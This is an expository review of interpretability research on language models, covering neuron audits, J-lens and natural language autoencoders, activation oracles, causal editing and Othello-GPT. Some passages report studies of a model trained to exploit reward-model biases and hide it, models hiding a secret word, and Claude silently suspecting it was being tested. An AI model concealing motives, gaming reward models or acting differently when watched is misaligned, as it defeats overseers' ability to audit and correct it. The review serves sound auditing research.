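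The main evidence for language models is a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. The audit counts neuron poles, the positive and negative ends of each neuron's range. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump.

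The audit is better evidence that people can describe what neurons do than that networks never use superposition. It counts each neuron's two poles separately, so a neuron can respond to two unrelated features, one at each pole, and still look clean. In the example with three features in two neurons, three of the four poles respond to a single feature, even though the layer is in superposition by construction.

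The improvement over earlier audits is also smaller than it first looks. In 2023 Cammarata's project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of the neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL interpretable. The project asked GPT-4 for a short explanation of each neuron, and for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons the explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's values. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in his newsletter that the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not compare like with like. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. This comparison is fairer because the model is the same, but "one main meaning" is still an easier standard than explaining more than half of the variation.

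The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how finely one divides them. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several AI agents to break down what makes a neuron fire into simple conditions and group these by meaning. At one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the method found an average of about five groups per neuron. This need not contradict Cammarata, who would count five closely related groups as one function with variations.

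### Predicting what a neuron will do

A better test of a description is whether it predicts anything. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026) ran this test on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides the neurons of each MLP layer into blocks called experts and sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to only a few of them.

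Tigges and colleagues began with ablation, which means switching off neurons to see how this affects the model. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' values to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%, so it depends mostly on a small number of strong activations. They then traced which parts of the network drive a neuron and which parts use its output, and grouped the neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some remained polysemantic even by this standard.

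AI agents experimented on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each one. From the description alone, a separate model could tell passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the model had to predict the neuron's value at each token. Switching a neuron off makes the network's predictions worse. In the range where neurons fire strongly, replacing the neuron's real values with the predicted ones repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. The descriptions could also be used to write new texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

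The 95% result is the weakest evidence here that a description is right. Most random passages are unrelated to a given neuron, so even a rough description will separate them from the passages that make it fire. For example, the appendix discusses a neuron that fires for Colorado and, rarely, for tornadoes. The description "Colorado" would do very well against random text but still be incomplete. The simulation result is more informative, since a wrong description should give wrong values at particular words.

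The ablation result may also partly depend on the choice of model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, finding the share of neurons each needed to keep the rise in loss to at most 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But larger models have many more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In Goodfire's own test model, the share under Goodfire's rule rises from 7.8% to about 18% when the count includes a block of always-on neurons that Goodfire had left untouched. A few strong neurons may dominate each layer, but explaining a single prediction in a large model would still require examining many neurons.

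### What neurons write

So far we have labeled neurons mostly by the inputs that make them fire, but we can also look at how they affect the output. Each MLP neuron in a language model has a fixed vector. Whenever the neuron fires, the model multiplies this vector by the neuron's activation and adds the result to a running total that later layers take as input.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this work in Anthropic's fellowship programme and reported it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They used the J-lens, a tool that translates such vectors into words, and checked their readings by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".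 Judged only by its inputs, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automatic description based on when it fires did not mention John.

Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented something related to the fact.

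The 1% figure concerns what neurons add to the output, while Cammarata's 90% concerns what their poles respond to, so the two are not directly comparable. The 1% figure also depends on treating "John" as one concept. The apostle and the program share only a name, so a unit that adds "John" for both has a single effect on the next word but does not represent a single thing in the world.

Neurons already have some practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons by their descriptions and outputs and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Like dictionaries, neurons tend to do worse than simpler tools when good labels for the concept are already available.

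### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, was one of the more prominent sceptics. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that he found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay was too loose about what counts as a neuron with a single meaning, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him.

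Part of the essay can serve as a reply. Cammarata accepts that the count depends on the threshold, but argues that it matters less than why things share a neuron. If "iy" and "do it yourself" share a neuron because the second use grew out of the first, knowing one use helps in finding the other, and a researcher can study the neuron directly. Under superposition, the grouping would be arbitrary, and a researcher who knew one use would learn almost nothing about the others. I think this difference is real, whatever the neuron is called.

 

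A determined observer can find some link between almost any two things. Mowshowitz's newsletter quotes one of Cammarata's better examples, a neuron that fired mostly on "pr" but also on Bengali text and on seemingly random strings of characters in web addresses. When Cammarata decoded the strings, they contained "pr" words, and so did the Bengali once it was translated. The proposed link could have failed this test. A link that someone thinks up after seeing all the examples deserves less trust until it has passed a similar one.

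According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also doubts that understanding some of what a neuron does can ever guarantee a full picture. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might play a part in a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. A set of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, and labeling each neuron doesn't explain what any of the pairs do. In Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Nanda argues that researchers need to explain how neurons connect into circuits.

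Tigges and colleagues' study partly meets the demand for circuits, because it sorts a neuron's firings by the parts of the network that drive and use them, but it does not guarantee completeness. The 2.9% rise in loss is an average over ordinary text, so it would hardly change if the discarded activations mattered only on one prompt in ten thousand. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) makes a related point about the choice of test prompts. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability largely to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which a sample of ordinary text is least likely to include.

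Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved from this goal to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### One neuron, several labels

The cat-and-car neuron shows how open a pattern of firing is to interpretation. Cammarata had seen the grid of images that most activate it hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. His answer was a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also fires for fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes lower its value.

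The label "cat face or car front" therefore leaves out much of what the neuron responds to. "V shape" is one alternative, but Hindustan Times describes the same neuron as a detector of pointy objects, and adds that it does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These two labels predict the same response to most of the reported images. They predict different responses to a printed letter V, which is not a pointy object, and to a cone seen from its tip, which is pointy but has a round outline. Showing the network both images would help to decide between the labels.

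Other choices of label are harder to settle by showing the neuron more images. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to make clear that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share. One could also extend the original label into a list: cat faces, car fronts, fox faces, certain flames, pool-table corners and so on. For any set of images that researchers have tried, some such list will fit the neuron's firing as well as "V shape" does. The shorter label helps researchers predict how the neuron will respond to images nobody has tried yet, which is a good reason to prefer it but a weaker reason to think the neuron represents V shapes.

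The choice of label affects what counts as a mistake. If the neuron stands for V shapes, it is correct to fire at a V-shaped flame. But if later layers use its firing only as evidence of a cat or a car, the old label might be better, on the theory that a unit's effects determine its meaning. Under that label, firing at the flame would be a false alarm, like the frog mistaking a bee for a fly.

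## Translating activations into words

A person comes up with a label such as "V shape" by studying what makes a neuron fire. Other methods translate an activation directly into words. This saves a lot of work and can suggest things nobody had thought to look for, but the words may be wrong.

### Lenses

A language model finishes by turning its last activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. It does this with a table of weights, the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row per token. The simplest lens, the logit lens, applies the same table to an activation h from a middle layer:

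logit lens(h) = W_U norm(h),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. According to Hugging Face's *J-Space*, this amounts to asking which token the model would produce if all the later layers added nothing.

The later layers do add something, and they may use different directions for the same concept. The J-lens, which Anthropic's researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for this by estimating what the later layers do to an activation on average. For each layer ℓ, it computes

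J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets is a table of slopes. Each entry tells how much one number in the final activation changes when one number in the middle activation changes slightly. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The lens applies this averaged table before the unembedding:

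J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Researchers usually look at the top few tokens.

Suppose a model's activations each have two numbers, and W_U has the row (1,0) for "spider" and (0,1) for "eight". The prompt asks how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and a middle layer's activation h is (0,1). If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives "eight". But if the later layers on average swap the two numbers, J_ℓh = (1,0), and the J-lens gives "spider".

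The averaging matters because a concept can affect the output in two ways. On this prompt, a stronger representation of spiders should make "eight" more likely, since the answer depends on it. On most other prompts, it would mainly make "spider" more likely. Averaging over many prompts keeps the effect on "spider" and mostly removes the effect on "eight". An older method, the tuned lens, fits a map for each layer to match the model's final output. The J-lens paper found that the tuned lens tends to give the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

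To test the J-lens, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, the lens gave "Soccer". When they swapped the lens's soccer direction with its rugby direction, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. The researchers also split each concept's usual activation pattern into a part made of 16 lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

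So the lens finds the part of an activation that drives what the model reports, and misses most of the rest. In one experiment, the model continued a story in the correct tense, but "past" did not appear in the lens unless the model was asked when the events took place. A concept's absence from the lens is therefore poor evidence that the network isn't using it. The basic lens also covers only concepts with a single-token name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the model. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, describes the lens as limited but useful, for example for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour.

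### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces several sentences rather than a ranked list of tokens. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built it like a sparse autoencoder, but with English text in place of the list of dictionary items. It has two parts, both adapted from the model under study.

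The first part, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token's usual numbers in this prompt are replaced by the activation h, and the verbaliser writes a description z of four or five short passages. The second part, the reconstructor, contains only the layers up to the one that h came from. It processes z, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of h. Training lowers the average squared error

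L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR is the reconstructor and every h has been scaled to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient steps. The verbaliser's output is sampled text, so it learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low rebuilding error more likely.

This loss doesn't require z to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, and first trained both parts on these lists. During later training, a penalty kept the verbaliser close to this style. The verbaliser thus describes activations as thoughts partly because it was trained on another model's guesses.

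The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, which is the same R² used for probes but computed over whole activations. The warm start reached about 0.3–0.4, and full training reached 0.6–0.8 on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests where they could predict what an activation should contain, and checked whether a grader could recover it from the description. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only a little. On classification questions, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they can be used to compare stages of training but do not show that NLAs reveal anything hidden.

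An auditing test comes closer to that. It used a version of Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's outputs during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors with an NLA but no access to the training data found the hidden motive 12–15% of the time. Without an NLA, they found it less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held traces of the documents that had taught the model about these biases. That is fine for an audit, but it makes it harder to tell how much of a description came from the activation.

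### Russian replies to English prompts

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the NLA's descriptions of the prompt repeatedly mentioned Russian, even before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply far more often than other foreign languages.

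Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies had mistakenly been left in the original language. They later found such data. This is good evidence because the data exist independently of the NLA and the guess could easily have been wrong.

This evidence supports the account of where the behaviour came from better than the description's wording. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker. But the model could have learned from the faulty data only to expect a Russian reply, without representing anything about the user, and the data fits both explanations equally well.

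### Models that answer questions about activations

If researchers already know what they want to ask, they can train a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples with known answers. The models had to answer questions about instructions in the original prompt, answer yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and predict the words just before or after those the activations came from.

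One test of the oracles used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had been trained only on the original model, which had no secret word, so its correct answers must have depended on the activations. This is less clear for the NLA in the auditing test.

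Supervised training requires examples with known answers, though, and the question itself can suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model had inferred that the user was Russian might just guess yes, whereas an NLA receives no such hint. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question could change the scores by 10%. One oracle confidently explained an answer about bypassing electronic locks with an invented story about memorable brand names.

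An oracle may also infer the surrounding text from the activation and answer from that text, as any reader could. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by giving the oracle activations from the earlier part of a model's written reasoning and asking it about the later part. This raised the score on their benchmark, where 0 is chance, from 0.244 to 0.310, and further changes raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles still often made things up.

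### Accurate rebuilding without a true description

The argument for trusting an NLA's description is that the reconstructor can accurately rebuild the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that accurate rebuilding doesn't show that the description is correct. They imagine a description that makes two claims about a state: that it fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, someone could delete the second claim, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, with little effect on the score.

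A false description can score well if the part that writes it and the part that reconstructs the activation from it share a private code, in which words have meanings specific to those two parts. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found such codes in all five standard training runs on artificial data whose true content was known exactly. Reconstruction depended on false wording, but with a separately trained reconstructor, most of this dependence disappeared while the dependence on true claims remained.

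The larger NLAs show little sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the activations rebuilt from them were only slightly less accurate. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) similarly found that paraphrasing a released NLA's description did only 2.1% as much damage as swapping in a different activation's description.

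Invented detail is a much bigger problem. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, 2026) retrained NLAs on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the NLAs got better at rebuilding activations. In four NLAs released by Anthropic, 76% to 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text.

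Some of these claims could be correct about the activation even if nothing in the text so far supports them, such as a claim about the model's prediction of what comes next. But many are errors. When a text gave the real name of a singer known as Jonn Hart, the NLA's description gave several other names that contradicted each other.

The descriptions still became more useful during training, in that a separate model could answer more questions from them. A wrong name still shows that the text is giving someone's real name, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs. Lek and colleagues also cite evidence that NLAs with different warm starts can rebuild activations about equally well even though their descriptions differ in plausibility.

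Dingeto replaced individual claims in a released NLA's descriptions with false alternatives and found that the reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. When Denamganaï used the reconstructor to compare descriptions, the original beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons, but it beat versions with one altered claim only 60.2% of the time. The standard error was 6.7 points, so the second result is hard to distinguish from chance.

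Denamganaï's result is less serious than it looks because the experiment depends on the original descriptions being true. If an original claim was already false, altering it only replaced one falsehood with another, and there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from either version. Lek and colleagues' figures suggest that the original claims would often be false.

The loss may be part of the problem. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1). The description "horizontal" rules out two of them, but the remaining two average to zero, so any guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. If the noisy copy leaves it unclear whether the activation was (1,0) or (0,1),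 "horizontal" shows that it was (1,0). On Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported or contradicted with this method, compared with 77.8% with the standard one.

### Checking a description

Anyone with the original text can check claims about it. For other claims, repetition helps somewhat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a claim about the text was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question about a secret word and kept only the cases where at least eight answers agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained, and checking for agreement cannot catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

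A probe can check a description's claims independently of the verbaliser. Dingeto trained a small language model to keep chosen facts decodable, then used a separate probe to score the claims in NLA descriptions. The probe ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. But someone has to choose the facts in advance, so the method loses much of the appeal of open-ended descriptions.

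Claims about what the model believes or intends are the hardest to check, and often the ones that matter most. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, Anthropic found signs in 16% of cases that the model suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this down. The figure for ordinary use of Claude was below 1%. More realistic prompts tended to lower such figures, which is consistent with the NLA detecting a real suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only that a prompt looks artificial would respond in the same way. Their concern may be justified, because the researchers' method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts in the control data as showing awareness of a test, and both were conversations about designing tests.

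## Changing an activation to test whether a concept is used

A very small network shows the difference between decodable and used information. It has one input x, two units h₁ = x and h₂ = x, and the output y = 2h₁. A probe can read x perfectly from either unit, but the network uses only the copy in h₁. When x is 3, both units are 3 and the output is 6. Overwriting h₂ with any value leaves the output at 6, while overwriting h₁ with 5 changes it to 10.

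To show that a concept is used, an edit has to change the output in the specific way that the proposed content predicts. *Representation in large language models* compares a map of Toronto that someone navigates by with one they use to soak up spilled milk. The second map also has an effect, but the effect has nothing to do with where the streets are. In the two-unit network, if h₁ stands for x, then setting h₁ to 5 should give the same output as an input of 5, and it does.

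### Ablation, steering and interchange

An ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on a randomly chosen input. These choices can give different results. If x averages 3 over the data, replacing h₁ with its average doesn't change the output on an input where x is 3, even though the output depends entirely on h₁.

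Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such choices on one scale. Take two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, and call a component's values on them a and a′. With the midpoint m = (a + a′)/2 and the difference Δ = a′ − a, overwriting the component with the value v is a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the component as it was on the first input, 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and −1 gives the component its value on the second input. Suppose h₁ is 3 on the first input and 1 on the second, so m is 2 and Δ is −2. Setting h₁ to zero is then a dose of −2, which pushes the unit past its value on the second input, even though it looks like a deletion.

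Steering adds a vector to an activation, h → h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector v can be a probe's weights, or the average activation on texts that show some behaviour minus the average on texts that don't. Barez and colleagues point out that steering along a probe's direction also tests the probe, since a consistent change in the behaviour is evidence that the direction affects it. This test is somewhat coarse. In the two-unit network, ridge regression would give both units equal weight, so steering might add (2,2) and turn (3,3) into (5,5). The output becomes 10, as predicted, even though changing one of the units had no effect.

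An interchange, also called activation patching, copies part of an activation from one run into another. If the first run has x = 3 and the second has x = 5, copying h₁ from the second run into the first gives an output of 10, and copying h₂ leaves it at 6. The network produces each copied number in a normal run, but the combination may still be new, because (5,3) never occurs when h₁ and h₂ always have the same value.

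### Othello-GPT

The best-known experiments of this kind use the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can alter squares far away.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The games were written as sequences using 60 symbols, one for each playable square, and the network learned to predict the next symbol. It was given no information that there was a board, that some symbols stood for neighbouring squares, or that discs changed colour. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only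 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with more than 25% on the random network. Their accuracy therefore depended on what the network had learned, but it didn't show that the network used this information to choose moves.

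To test this, the researchers edited the board. Suppose black is to move, A1 is empty, B1 has a white disc and C1 a black one. Black can play A1, because this traps the disc on B1. If B1 were black, there would be nothing to trap on that line, and A1 would be illegal unless it trapped discs in another direction. The researchers took the activation x after the latest move and adjusted it in small steps,

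x → x − α ∂L/∂x,

where L measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board. Editing one layer was unlikely to be enough, because later layers also draw on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the old board. The researchers therefore repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth onwards.

If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. The edited network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 for the unedited network scored against the same edited boards. On boards that no legal game could reach, where the network couldn't have learned its answers from examples, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

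The researchers also edited squares one at a time to see which ones a predicted move depended on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost always the squares that made the move legal.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because of their labels, not because the network stored the board in some complicated way. The network predicts moves for both players, so it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly.

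Linear probes for colour had failed because a disc's colour depends on the product of two values. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when the product sm is 1. No weighted sum of s and m can give their product, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. The successful probes had probably been multiplying s and m themselves.

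Nanda and colleagues could now edit the board by adding one vector per layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per board, compared with 2.72 without the edit, and erasing a disc left 0.02. This was about as good as the earlier method for flipping discs and better for erasing them. The earlier edits had worked well even though they used the wrong labels, black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". When black is to move, changing a disc from white to black is the same as changing it from "yours" to "mine", so both sets of labels predict the same legal moves. To choose between them, researchers had to compare moves by both players. An edit can therefore show that the network uses information about the board without showing how the network encodes that information.

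### How much of a board it is

Most discs aren't flipped on any given move, which makes the board easier to predict. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore uses a baseline that assumes no disc ever changes colour. The "mine or yours" probe closes 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so it decodes more than a list of past moves. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on the game and found that they all learned the layout of the board, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of network.

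It is less clear whether the network first computes the board and then uses it to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and does so more often towards the end. They suggest that simple shortcuts may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with 0.112 errors per board, so the network seems to use both this representation and the shortcuts.

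Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the parts of the network that predict moves from the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a short set of rules about the board explained at least 70% of the variation in the neuron's value. Some neurons respond when a particular diagonal makes a square legal. They ablated the neurons for one such pattern and checked how often the square's probability fell below a tenth of its original value. Outside the centre of the board, this happened in 34.4% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 7.9% of positions where another pattern did. The neurons do roughly what their rules describe, but in most positions the network has some other way to predict the move.

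In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello also rely on the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks a little further on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to games that lead to different boards. On scales where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.703 for same-board games and 0.624 for different-board games. A transformer not previously trained on Othello scored 0.708 and 0.843.

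The Othello networks tended to treat different boards as the same if they had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to report the board, it often got squares wrong but still reported a board with the right legal moves. This is consistent with the editing experiments, which didn't change the weights and measured only legal moves. Together, the results suggest that the network stores the board to the extent that legal moves depend on it, and that other tasks don't automatically benefit.

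The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and linked this to a qualified kind of understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the narrower claim that the network has learned a representation of the board that helps it predict moves. The experiments don't seem to support anything stronger.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

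The Othello edits test the informal hypothesis that the network computes the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. Causal abstraction makes such hypotheses precise. In this framework, an algorithm describes a network if changing a variable in the algorithm and changing its counterpart in the network always give matching results.

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c. One algorithm first computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. To claim that the network works this way, a researcher has to choose which part of the network corresponds to S and how to translate that part's activation into a value of S. Every edit to this part of the network then corresponds to an edit of S. Write τ for the translation of states and ω for the translation of edits. The condition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is

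τ(Run(Nᵢ)) = Run(A_ω(i)),

where Nᵢ is the network after edit i, and A_ω(i) is the algorithm after the corresponding edit. Editing and running the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the edit and running the algorithm. Mathematicians say that the two routes commute. The condition has to hold for every edit that the translation covers, including leaving everything alone.

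Suppose the network has a middle layer with two units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and outputs h₁ + h₂. For the inputs (1,2,3), the output is 6. For (4,5,7), S is 9. Setting S to 9 when the algorithm runs on (1,2,3) gives 9 + 3 = 12. Copying h₁ from the network's run on (4,5,7) into its run on (1,2,3) also gives 12. The two results match for any other pair of inputs too, so h₁ corresponds to S.

Another algorithm first computes T = b + c and then outputs a + T. It gives the right answer for every input, so testing the network's ordinary behaviour can't rule it out as an account of how the network reaches its answer, but examining the middle layer can. The inputs (1,2,3) and (2,1,3) both produce the activation (3,3), but T is 5 for the first and 4 for the second. Because the same activation occurs with different values of T, nothing in the layer can correspond to T.

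A variable's counterpart can be several units. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives an example in which a variable records whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are equal. Its counterpart is a pair of neurons with the values ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). Both are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive otherwise, so the pair translates to "equal" only when the two neurons have the same value.

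In large networks, researchers can test only a sample of edits, and they report how often the network's output matches the algorithm's. They also have to find the counterpart. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, describe a common method called distributed alignment search (DAS). It learns a table of weights W that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and it reserves some of these coordinates for the variable. An interchange then builds the activation

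ĥ = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h + D W h′],

where h comes from the first run, h′ from the second, I is the identity matrix, and D picks out the reserved coordinates. Training adjusts W so that these interchanges give the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The search looks for edits that work, so it can also find edits that work for the wrong reason, and more than one algorithm may match the same network.

### States the network never reaches

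A small change to the two-unit network shows how an edit can succeed for the wrong reason. Let the output be

y = 2h₁ + 2 ReLU(h₂ − h₁).

Both units still equal x, so the second term is zero for every real input, and the network behaves exactly as before. Copying h₂ from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 3 gives an output of 6 + 2 × 2 = 10, as we would expect if the network read x from h₂. But the edit has switched on a path that no real input uses. Copying h₂ from a run with x = 1 would have revealed the problem, because the output stays at 6 instead of falling to 2.

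Most edits produce at least somewhat unnatural activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0,0). Copying the first coordinate of (1,0) into (0,1) gives (1,1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues measured three common methods, including DAS, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural range. Often this does no harm, because the unusual part does not affect later layers. But the researchers also built a small network in which adding the average difference between two classes changed the answer only by activating a neuron that was inactive on every natural input.

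To measure how misleading this can be, Liu and Chen (*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, 2026) planted hidden paths in four language models. The paths had no effect on any test prompt, so they could switch them off and see which successful edits had depended on them. One task was to continue sentences such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". When DAS searched for the gender variable in models with the more visible kinds of planted path, 81–100% of its successful edits relied mainly on those paths. Measuring how far the edited activation was from natural ones didn't help detect this. On this task, edits that worked through a planted path were often closer to natural activations than genuine edits were.

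In the original models, by contrast, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. In tests with planted paths, the same check detected 80–94% of the cases where single neurons left their range, but no more than 2.6% of those where only the combination of values was unnatural. The low figure is therefore good evidence that successful standard edits rarely depend on pushing single neurons out of range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations.

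### Spare copies and counterweights

An ablation can also miss a real dependence. If the two-unit network's output were 2 max(h₁, h₂), with x positive, setting either unit alone to zero would change nothing, but setting both to zero would make the output zero. A researcher who ablated only h₂ would see no change, just as in the original network, where h₂ was unused.

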